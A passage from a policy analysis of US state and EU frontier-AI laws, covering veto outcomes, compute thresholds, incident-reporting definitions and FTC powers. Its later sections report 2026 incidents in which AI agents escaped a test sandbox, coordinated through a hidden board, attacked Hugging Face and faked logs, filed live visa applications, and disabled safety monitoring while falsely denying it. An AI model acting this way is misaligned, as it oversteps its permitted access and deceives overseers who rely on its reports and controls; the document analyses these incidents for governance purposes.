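| California SB 53 (2025) | Narrow: frontier developers | Mainly narrow rules; substance of the safety framework left open | Disclosure, plus following one's own framework | Law |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Narrow: frontier developers | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Law |
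| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Narrow: frontier developers | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, plus yearly audits | Law |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Broad: makers and users of AI for important decisions | Mainly narrow: notices and deadlines, with standards for when they apply | Disclosure, plus human review | Law |
| New York A3411-B, accuracy notices (2026) | Very broad: all generative AI | Narrow rule | Disclosure | Veto |
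| EU AI Act, most capable models (2024) | Narrow: frontier developers | Broad standard | Conduct | Law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (2024) | Broad: many products and uses | Broad standards | Conduct | Law, but postponed |

Ten of these texts are American. Five of them are law today, and the other five were vetoed, repealed or replaced.

| American measures whose main duty or scope was | Law today | Vetoed, repealed or replaced |
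|---|---|---|
| Narrow in scope | 3 | 2 |
| Broad in scope | 2 | 3 |
| A broad standard | 0 | 4 |
| Mainly narrow rules | 5 | 1 |
| Conduct | 1 | 4 |
| Disclosure | 4 | 1 |

A bill's precision and the type of duty it imposed affected its outcome much more than its scope, which made little difference. The effects of precision and type of duty are hard to separate because all four American broad standards were also conduct duties. Texas is the only American case that separates them, because its law regulates conduct but dropped the duty of reasonable care and punishes only deliberate wrongdoing. One case can't settle the matter, but it suggests that American governors and legislatures have mainly resisted holding companies responsible for carelessness.

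The result for precision also depends on how one codes SB 53. It sets dates and headings but lets each company decide how safe to be, so one could call its main duty a standard. If so, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law would have to be recoded as standards too, and three of seven broad standards would be law today, compared with two of three narrow rules. The result for type of duty wouldn't change.

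### The accuracy notice that Hochul vetoed

The American disclosure bill that failed was also the simplest measure in the table. In 2024, Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York legislators (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Two of them, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, responded with a bill requiring generative AI systems to warn users about mistakes.

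The version New York legislators introduced in January 2025 required a warning that output might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", and the warning had to be "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" of this (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A3411B*, 2025). Legislators later softened the text by dropping "inappropriate" and "consistently" and cutting the fine from $25,000 to $1,000 (LexBlog, 2026). The final bill, 30 lines long, required a company to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice on the system's user interface" that the output might be inaccurate.

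That is almost entirely a narrow rule, because the legislature chose both the message and the place. The exception is "clearly and conspicuously", a standard that the bill did not define. New York's 2025 law on personalised prices was more exact. It gave companies the sentence they had to display ("This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data") and explained what counted as a clear and conspicuous disclosure.

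According to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill on 28 January 2026. The Senate passed it on 9 March, by 58 votes to 2 according to PRIA's *New York A 3411*.

Industry groups then turned to the governor. On 11 August the American Fintech Council's *NY* (2026), a letter asking for a veto, objected to "a one-size-fits-all notice across materially different technologies". Two weeks later CCIA (2026) told Hochul that the bill left key terms undefined, citing "consistently" and "inappropriate". Neither word was in the final text, though the legislature's own summary still said "consistently", which may explain that error. CCIA had a stronger case when it objected to "conspicuously" and asked how a system that only speaks could display anything. It also warned that people stop noticing a warning they see too often.

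Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November. She wrote that it took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" to all generative AI "regardless of context", and that it might present "constitutional and pragmatic challenges". According to Campbell, she was concerned that it covered artistic and expressive content that nobody intends as fact, and that it might violate federal free-speech protections.

She had a reasonable point about scope. A warning about inaccuracy is useful on an answer about tax law but not on a picture of a dragon, which can't be inaccurate. The bill covered images, video and audio as well as text and, on LexBlog's reading, also tools that a company uses only internally. The fine applied separately to each user who got no notice, so a company that failed to notify 100,000 users could have owed $100 million. But a company could have avoided the fine by displaying one line on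 the screen. ChatGPT already did this, while Grok, the chatbot on X, had a warning only in its terms of service.

An exemption for artistic tools would have answered much of Governor Hochul's objection. She could have asked for one in a chapter amendment, as she did with other bills that month. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) counts 61 bills in the batch Hochul had just finished. She vetoed 21 of them and signed at least five in exchange for changes. After working on the bill's wording with industry, Vanel had believed it was already flexible enough for different platforms. He said he hoped to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027.

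Four days after the veto, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*). Within a week, she had rejected a disclosure duty for all generative AI and accepted an outright ban on one kind of product. The usual claim about broad and narrow bills fits the veto only if "broad" refers to scope, and fits the toy ban only if a ban on a small category counts as narrow. Few politicians want to defend talking toys, so the subject of the ban may have mattered more than its form.

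### What the trackers count

Several organisations count state AI bills, and their totals differ because they define an AI bill differently. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from a firm that tracks legislation for companies, found 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. It sorted the 144 laws as follows:

- 67 dealt with deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video of people
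- 28 imposed duties on private companies that develop or use AI
- 22 imposed duties only on government
- 27 imposed no duties at all, for example by setting up a study group

The relevant laws here are the 28 that impose duties on companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), published in November when there were 26, classed 21 as narrow and five as broad. It counts a law as broad if it isn't limited to a particular industry or use, so SB 53 qualifies even though it covers only a handful of companies. The figures don't show whether a law's duties are rules or standards.

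Other trackers count different things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only bills likely to affect private AI developers and users. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents startups, gives the number of bills introduced that year. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), written for a research centre at New York University, counts the laws enacted by 1 July.

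| Kind of bill | Introduced | Enacted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | MultiState |
| Bills affecting private AI companies, 2025 | 210 | 20, including some awaiting a governor's decision | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Broad duties on companies that use AI, 2025 | About 12 | None of those on algorithmic discrimination | MultiState |
| All AI bills, 2026 | Over 1,500 | 109 by 1 July | Engine; Brennen |
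| Companion chatbots, 2026 | Over 100 | 14 by 1 July | Brennen |
| Frontier models, 2026 | A handful | 1, in Illinois | Brennen |

Brennen describes 2026 as "the near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection". That fits the claim that broad bills fail because they are broad, but the failures of 2025 are weaker evidence for it than they look, because only about 12 percent of all AI bills became law that year. If a dozen broad bills each had the same chance of passing, all twelve would still fail about one time in five.

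Narrow bills usually fail too. Of more than 100 chatbot bills, 14 became law, a success rate of less than 14 percent and hardly better than the rate for all AI bills in 2025. New AI laws are mostly narrow largely because legislators introduce so many narrow bills. The dozen broad bills were only 1 percent of the bills introduced in 2025, so even at the average rate they would have produced one or two laws.

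Some chatbot laws go further than requiring a notice. According to Engine, which opposes such laws and may describe them unfavorably, Oregon's lets individuals sue, and Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. If that description is right, Tennessee accepted a far harsher conduct duty than the one Newsom vetoed, on a subject that worried parents.

### Liability, cost and organised opposition

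Companies often say that a duty of care exposes them to unpredictable liability. NetChoice (2025), requesting a veto of the RAISE Act, warned of liability for "vague, unpredictable, and ill-defined misuses". This fear is plausible. Suppose an audit costs a company $5 million a year, while a duty of care creates a one in a thousand chance each year of a $10 billion judgment. The duty of care costs only twice as much on average, $10 million a year, but the company can budget for the audit and might not survive the judgment.

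Complaints about vagueness are a poor guide to what companies would accept, because CCIA made the same complaint about a one-line notice. The changes that governors and legislators chose are better evidence. Colorado dropped its duty of care even though a presumption in the law already made that duty more predictable, and Hochul had New York's ban on dangerous releases removed rather than defined. In both states, the liability itself seems to have been at least as unwelcome as the uncertainty about its limits.

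Predictable costs explain less about the fate of frontier laws. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which requires an expensive yearly audit, after opposing similar efforts. New York's notice would have cost almost nothing, yet its opponents won. Cost probably mattered more in Colorado, where the legislature repealed the duty of reasonable care along with fairly precise duties on ordinary businesses, such as yearly assessments.

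Technology groups opposed nearly every American measure in the table, including those that became law, so opposition alone can't explain why some failed. How united the opponents are may matter more. In May 2025 NetChoice, CCIA, the Business Software Alliance and others sent a joint letter against the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). They objected to "a prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", meaning one that requires developers to prevent harm before release. But Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, so a governor who signed either one could cite a leading developer's support.

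A wide scope also brings in opponents from outside the AI industry. Campbell found that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had lobbied Hochul on the accuracy notice, alongside groups representing OpenAI and Meta. Film companies had no reason to lobby over a law for five frontier developers. Hochul's "one-size-fits-all" repeats a phrase from the fintech letter, but the complaint is too common to prove that she took her reasons from lobbyists.

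### One person with a veto

American legislatures have been willing to pass broad duties. All five of the unsuccessful American measures passed both chambers and then met objections from governors. Governors vetoed three, Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the condition that it be replaced, and Polis asked for changes to Colorado's law from the day he signed it.

When one person can veto a bill, its fate depends on that person's particular doubts. The accuracy notice got 58 votes in a 63-member Senate, well over the two-thirds needed there to override a veto, and it still died. In the EU, where no one person has a veto, the broad duty on frontier models survived the objections of three large governments. This comparison is only suggestive, because the EU differs from American states in many other ways, including having few frontier developers.

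Vetoes are also fairly ordinary. Hochul rejected about a third of the bills in Clark's batch, including one protecting pollinator-friendly gardens from homeowners' associations. A third is not her usual rate, since the batch contained several controversial bills and her first vetoes of the year, but an AI bill can fail for the same reasons as any other bill. Vetoes explain how a bill can fail late in the process, but the same governors signed the successful measures, so the veto power alone doesn't explain which bills fail.

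### Vague laws and compelled speech

The US Constitution limits both broad standards and disclosure rules. Its guarantee of due process rules out laws that are too vague to follow, such as Montana's speed law, or that let officials enforce them as they like. In 1982, however, the US Supreme Court held that laws regulating business may be less precise than criminal laws, especially if they carry only civil penalties. A company can take legal advice before it acts, and "reasonable care" is a familiar test. SB 1047 and Colorado's 2024 law carried civil penalties, so a court would probably not have struck down their duties of care for vagueness alone. xAI's case against Colorado has not produced a ruling on this.

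Disclosure rules face a different objection, because the First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let governments require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts review other compelled statements more strictly. Replacing a broad safety duty with a disclosure duty therefore removes one constitutional problem but may create a First Amendment one.

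CCIA told Hochul that courts allow compulsory warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes. That overstates the law. A federal court upheld New York's notice about personalised prices, which has nothing to do with settled science, although LexBlog reports that the case is on appeal. Engine reports that another federal court declined to block California's requirement that developers publish information about their training data. A warning that generative AI can be wrong is also hardly controversial. The bill was more open to legal challenge where it applied to fiction and art, which are neither advertising nor statements of fact.

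Hochul could fairly have worried about a lawsuit, but she signed the RAISE Act, which also imposes disclosure duties, despite the same free-speech objection from NetChoice. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she asked for more publication in the form of frameworks "with standardized criteria". A requirement that a few developers describe their own safety work is easier to defend than one that puts the same notice on every image generator, so the constitutional argument is also partly about scope.

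### Preemption and public alarm

The threat of federal preemption may have changed what states legislate on. President Trump's December 2025 order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funds over burdensome AI laws, but it listed child safety and data centres among the subjects to leave alone. States have since been active on both. Brennen found that 29 states had passed AI laws by July 2026, down from 39 a year earlier.

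States with no new AI law had an average of $921 million in broadband money at stake, compared with $742 million for states with one, as one would expect if the threat had worked. But Brennen calculated that counting California among the states with a new law would reverse the pattern, and California has since passed several. The order also didn't stop Illinois, and it came too late to explain the vetoes of SB 1047 and Virginia's bill.

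Public alarm helps explain why some strict laws pass. The Future of Privacy Forum links the wave of chatbot laws to court cases and news reports about chatbots that allegedly encouraged young people to kill themselves. Frontier safety bills used to have no such incident behind them, because the harms they addressed had not happened. An incident did prompt the accuracy notice, but that incident was more than two years old when the bill reached Hochul, and its best-known victims were politicians.

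### One governor's change of mind

The best comparison is between Governor Newsom's decisions on two California bills, because the governor, the state and many of the companies were the same. He vetoed SB 1047, objecting mainly to its scope, then signed SB 53, which had much the same scope but no duty of care. This suggests that SB 1047 failed because of the type of duty it imposed, and in particular the liability that went with it, rather than its breadth.

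Newsom probably didn't object to breadth itself, since in 2026 he backed mandatory standards that his office described as being for all AI companies. But by then the summer's break-ins had happened, models were far more capable, and the new plan had a state agency spell out the standards in advance. He may also have had a presidential campaign in mind. The comparison can't show which of these factors led him to back the standards.

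The governor's term ends in January, so he will also probably never have to sign a law based on the strict duties he recommends, face companies' objections to its exact wording, or decide whether the final bill is worth the risk.

California's second reversal concerned chatbots. In 2025 Newsom vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum had counted among that year's 20 successful bills because it had passed the legislature. Engine reports that the bill's supporters then proposed a ballot initiative with some of the country's strictest limits on children's access to chatbots. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 Newsom had signed new chatbot bills, including one that requires independent child safety audits. Here too, alarm, experience and political pressure all pushed toward regulation.

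### Weaknesses of the comparison

Ten American texts are too few for statistics, and they aren't independent. Two are versions of the RAISE Act, two are successive Colorado laws, Wiener wrote both frontier bills from California, and Illinois copied most of its law from other states. The table also leaves out bills that died in committee. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) codes bills by scope and by kinds of duty, such as assessments, notices and third-party review. Its categories don't separate standards from rules, so a larger test of precision would require reading and coding several hundred bills.

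Amendments also make the comparison harder. Legislators have usually spent months removing the provisions that drew the most opposition before a bill reaches the governor. Amendments to SB 1047 removed its new agency and the possibility of fines when no harm had occurred, and Newsom still vetoed it. Nobody knows how he would have treated the original bill, or whether SB 53 would have become law if it had kept its audit requirement.

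Legislators also draft bills with the governor in mind. A senator who expects a veto of any duty of care may introduce a disclosure bill instead, and the abandoned idea never appears in a tracker. The broad bills that reach a governor may then have unusually strong support, in which case their record understates how hard it is to enact one. The record could also overstate the difficulty, because some legislators vote for a strict bill expecting the governor to veto it or negotiate it down. In that case, a vote of 58 to 2 is weaker evidence of support than it appears.

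## Which form keeps pace with AI capabilities?

In theory, rules go out of date faster than standards because lawmakers fix a rule's content in advance. Two rules in frontier AI laws are already old enough to check whether this has happened. The American compute threshold dates from 2023. California's definition of a critical safety incident took effect in January 2026, and the first hard case under it arose within about six months.

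### Where the compute thresholds came from

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this number as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the number remained in state law. Probably no model in use had reached 10^26 by mid-2024, so the American threshold effectively applied to the next generation of models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covered models already in use, such as GPT-4.

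Biden's order also set a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A similar threshold would have answered part of Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models, but neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 included one.

In a summary of expert workshops held in 2023, Toner and Fist pointed out that "frontier" can mean the models pushing the limits of what AI can do, which change every year. It can also mean any model above a certain level of danger, including old ones that newer models have overtaken. A fixed threshold for computing power matches both meanings less well over time. As companies buy more computing power, unremarkable models pass the threshold, and as training methods improve, dangerous models can stay below it.

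The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by June 2025, and developers had been announcing about two a month. At that pace there would be about 65 by the end of November 2026, and the real number is probably higher. Only a few models had plausibly passed 10^26 by mid-2025, but the large developers have released many models since, so the total may now be between 10 and 40. Both estimates are rough because companies often don't publish how much computing power they used.

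### What better training does to a fixed number

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If it halves every h months, then after t months a developer can match a 10^26 model with 10^26 ÷ 2^(t/h) operations. After two years, that gives:

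| Halving time | Operations needed to match the original model | Above California's 10^26? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

So if a model trained with 10^26 operations and released today could help someone make a biological weapon, a model with the same ability would probably fall outside California's law by the end of 2028. The estimate comes from data up to 2023 on how well models predict text, and progress on dangerous abilities may be faster or slower. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the later model would need well under 10^26 operations.

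The threshold still works fairly well for companies trying to build the most capable model in the world. They will generally use as much computing power as they can afford, so a law with a 10^26 threshold will keep covering them, but it will miss companies that reproduce their results a year or two later using less computing power.

Distillation makes that easier. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. That figure left out the cost of the more powerful model whose output DeepSeek used to train V3.

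Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model and then 2 × 10^25 to train a smaller one that learns from it. SB 53 counts the operations used in a model's original training run and later modifications, but does not mention any model it learned from. By that count, the smaller model is at a fifth of the threshold, although producing it took 3.2 × 10^26 operations in total. If it then escaped the company's control and hurt someone, the company would not have to report the incident, because SB 53 only encourages reporting for models below the threshold.

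Casper and colleagues would count all the resources a developer uses to produce the final model, including those used to build the teacher model. They would exempt resources that anyone can download free. They would also exempt work done only to make a model safer, so that developers don't cut safety work to stay under a threshold. A developer could abuse the first exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it, so Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months.

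Computing power that a company uses after training is a separate problem. A reasoning model works through many steps before it answers, and it can often solve harder problems if it gets more time. Caputo argues that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" would have to be stretched considerably to include the computing power used for this reasoning. SB 53 counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error that developers use to improve reasoning. It does not count the computing power a model uses to reason after training, or distinguish between running one copy of a model and running a thousand that cooperate.

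Companies may also change how they count compute to stay below a threshold. Toner and Fist compare compute thresholds to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones.

### Regulating by cost, revenue or company

SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if it passed both the compute threshold and $100 million in training costs. *Legal Considerations* notes that the cost test would have made the bill narrower over time, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. If a training run cost $120 million in 2024 and prices fell by a quarter each year, the same run would cost $67.5 million in 2026, and the model would be exempt although it was no less dangerous. Casper and colleagues prefer separate thresholds, so that passing either one brings a model under the law. If a model had to pass both, a developer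 could stay below the cost threshold by replacing human-written training data with machine-generated data, which is cheaper but takes much more computing power.

Revenue is easier to check than computing power, and better algorithms don't reduce it. It is also a reasonable guide to which companies can afford lawyers and auditors. But it is a weak indicator of danger, and SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2026 has the heavier duties only from January 2027. Since a company must also pass the compute threshold, the revenue test can't cover a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses.

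A legislature could instead regulate the company and everything it develops. Casper and colleagues suggest considering this approach or regulating whole families of related models, because two versions of a model may differ by only a little extra training. Regulating the company would avoid arguments over whether a variant counts as new. It would also cover accidents during testing, which can happen before anyone has totaled a model's training compute. There are far fewer frontier companies than frontier models, so a regulator could get to know the companies.

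Companies can game this kind of definition too. A proposed California ballot measure, *AI Worker Protection*, would apply to companies that meet several conditions. One is having either their main frontier research site in California or at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. A company based in Seattle with 110 such employees in San Francisco could move eleven of them out of the state and no longer be covered. Research spending, which the November report to Newsom favoured as a test, is harder to shift, though accountants would disagree about what counts as research.

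No company-based test deals well with models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto showing that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A criminal who released such a worm would not be a frontier developer under any of these definitions, so the reporting duties in California and New York would not apply, though laws against hacking would.

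### SB 53 and the incidents of 2026

SB 53's incident rule had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company was testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

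Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents were in effect trying to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 of them found a hidden message board where agents left each other notes, and about 700 joined the attack. According to an independent report by the research organisation METR, the agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares the hack with two other episodes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how, in May and August, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened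 the company's safety monitoring while doing routine programming.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Hugging Face hack | Visa applications | Weakened monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | No reported injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An attack that no human directed, but no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No | No |
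| Loss of control, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | Arguably loss of control, but no injury | No reported injury |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably yes | No reported deception | Possibly, in one case |

The fourth kind is the only one that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face hack. Agents that fake their logs are deceiving the company that reads them, obviously to defeat its monitoring. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not lying. The deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without being told to, which looks like good evidence that it did. But an official could argue that stealing test answers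 is very different from killing 50 people.

Snow also spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the faked logs. His office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach connected with an AI developer. That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the fourth definition.

The October cases fit the wording better in that neither happened in a test, but less well in that neither agent clearly used deception to subvert monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it had earlier been told not to send messages. This was dangerous but involved no obvious deception. The other removed a monitoring tool while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it had not. Because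 the false statement came after the removal, a lawyer could argue that the agent used deception only to hide the subversion, not to carry it out. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence and said it had no satisfying explanation.

Much of the gap was deliberate, so it is weak evidence that narrow rules can't keep up. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that late amendments had narrowed some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". A different narrow rule would have covered the hack, such as one requiring a report within 15 days whenever a model enters another organisation's computers without permission. Legislators knew enough to write that rule in 2025, since AI-enabled hacking and loss of control both appear in SB 53's opening findings.

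Even so, the replacement rule would not cover the October cases, and probably not the visa applications, which the model submitted through a public form. Any list of events will omit something that a future model does, which is the usual reason for ending a list with a general clause. SB 53 in effect has such a clause, since "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a standard. That clause did not help in July, partly because no agency had explained in advance what it covered, and a company that was unsure had little reason to read it broadly.

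In September, less than a year after signing SB 53, Newsom asked for the definition to include loss-of-control incidents, and he repeated the request in the recommendations he published in November. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that companies report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends specifying what data they must keep, requiring independent investigations of serious cases, and testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. This protection matters more as the definition widens, because companies will not volunteer embarrassing near misses if each one may lead to a fine.

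OpenAI notified EU authorities about the hack, according to GovAI. The EU's broader duty therefore seems to have been more effective than California's at getting information to officials, though GovAI points out that it does not require an outside investigation. METR was able to investigate the hack because OpenAI allowed it. The company limited the period METR could examine to 18 days, and METR agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

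The White House has moved faster than any legislature. Hoefer reports that in October a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and within days it put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. But Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that requires such reports, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

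### An old standard meets new incidents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could start investigating without a new law because it has been able to act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. Congress did not write the test for either deception or unfairness with computers in mind. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause customers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

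By early October 2026 the FTC had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent each of the two companies a document demand of more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). It asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and privacy policies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) describes the demands as part of a consumer protection investigation.

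The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is comparing what the companies promised with what they knew. Suppose a company sold an agent to small businesses as one that "only uses systems you authorise", after its own tests had shown the agent breaking into other systems. That would be a strong deception case, however the agent had broken in. A standard against deception does not have to name a type of model, a capability or an amount of computing power.

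The Hugging Face hack is a harder case for the FTC. It took place during an internal test, so it may not have misled any customer. The agency could argue that the attack endangered people whose data was on Hugging Face's servers, but it would have to show that a substantial injury was at least likely. Because the ban protects consumers, a company could run many dangerous experiments before one was likely to cause them such an injury. A company that makes few promises about safety is also harder to accuse of deception.

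The FTC has applied the same words to a new technology before. Hackers broke into the computers of the Wyndham hotel group three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole customers' payment details. No statute specified how a hotel should secure its network, so the FTC sued in 2012, arguing that Wyndham's weak security was unfair to customers. A federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that the ban could cover poor cybersecurity. The standard thus covered a technology that did not exist when Congress wrote it, but the court ruled about six years after the last break-in, a period that would span several generations of AI models at the 2026 pace of development.

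An investigation can change a company's behaviour while it is still under way. On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, on the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models. The threat of a large penalty is weaker, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It has to obtain an order first, and can seek fines if the company violates that order.

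Negligence law adapts in a similar way, without anyone having to amend a statute. In March 1928, two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey because neither had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners responsible anyway, because radios were cheap and useful and the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them. A court could reason the same way about an AI company that failed to isolate its test systems when good methods were available, even if its competitors were equally careless. But the tugboat owners didn't find out what the law required of them until four years after the loss.

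### Can disclosure keep up by itself?

Disclosure laws are sometimes presented as a way around this problem. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's study of the California, New York and Illinois laws for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A statute that required one particular safeguard might be obsolete in a year. If a statute instead requires a company to describe its current safeguards and follow that description, the company's duties change whenever its methods do.

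SB 53 offers some support for this. One of the ten topics in a safety framework is the risk from a company's internal use of its models, including models that circumvent oversight. Legislators wrote that loosely worded heading in 2025, and it describes the incidents of 2026 quite well, whereas the law's precise definition of an incident, a list of events with casualty figures attached, does not.

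But a company can comply by writing a poor answer under a required heading. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should also require reasonable safeguards, as New York's original RAISE Act did, and let agencies turn good industry practice into binding minimum standards. Without a minimum, a company can weaken its framework as well as strengthen it. Suppose a developer promises in 2026 to keep test models on computers with no internet connection. In 2027 it finds this slow, so it changes the promise to "appropriate network controls" and publishes a justification. The framework is up to date and the change is public, but the protection is weaker even though the models are more capable.

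Bailey's case is strongest as an argument about timing, since he calls transparency a starting point. Toner and Fist similarly argued in 2023 that it was too early to write particular safety tests into law. They proposed that developers first report the tests they were running, and that regulators then turn those tests into specific requirements. That plan depends on someone writing those requirements, and ARI's main practical complaint about SB 53 is that it gives no agency the power to do so.

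### Four ways to update a law

Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend whether to change them. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know early whether the law will apply to it.

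The list does not include "critical safety incident", the definition that failed its first test, so the department has no duty to review it. The department can also only recommend changes, and the legislature would still have to pass a bill. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, though an urgency bill can take effect at once if two-thirds of each chamber votes for it. If legislators widen the incident definition through an ordinary bill in 2027, the change will apply from January 2028, about 18 months after the Hugging Face hack. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall by nearly four-fifths in that time.

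| Method | Example | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual review | SB 53's three definitions | An agency, then the legislature | The legislature can ignore the advice |
| Delegated power | The European Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold | A regulator | Courts may limit the power; the regulator needs expert staff |
| Expiry date | The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | The legislature | The law can lapse when it is still needed |
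| Incorporated technical standard | The EU's harmonised standards | A standards body | The standard may be late |

Regulators with delegated power can usually update rules faster than a legislature can. The European Commission can change the compute threshold and add new capability tests to reflect better algorithms or more efficient chips, and the change stands unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. SB 1047 would have given a California agency a similar power over its compute threshold. Casper and colleagues think officials should revisit thresholds every three to six months, which no legislature could do.

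*Legal Considerations* warns that American courts can strike down a regulation on grounds that would not work against a statute. Federal courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and they expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. A legislature that wants an agency to update a definition should therefore name the definition, say what the agency may change, and give the agency a test to apply. State courts have their own doctrines, but the practical advice is similar. A provision such as "The agency may lower the compute threshold if models below it create a catastrophic risk" would survive a challenge more easily than a general instruction to keep the law current.

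An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a law, but it favours whoever would benefit if the law lapsed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks, lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it, and was not revived until November. A frontier AI law could lapse in the same way during a budget dispute. It is safer to set an initial number that stays in force until an agency replaces it, as Biden's order and SB 1047 did.

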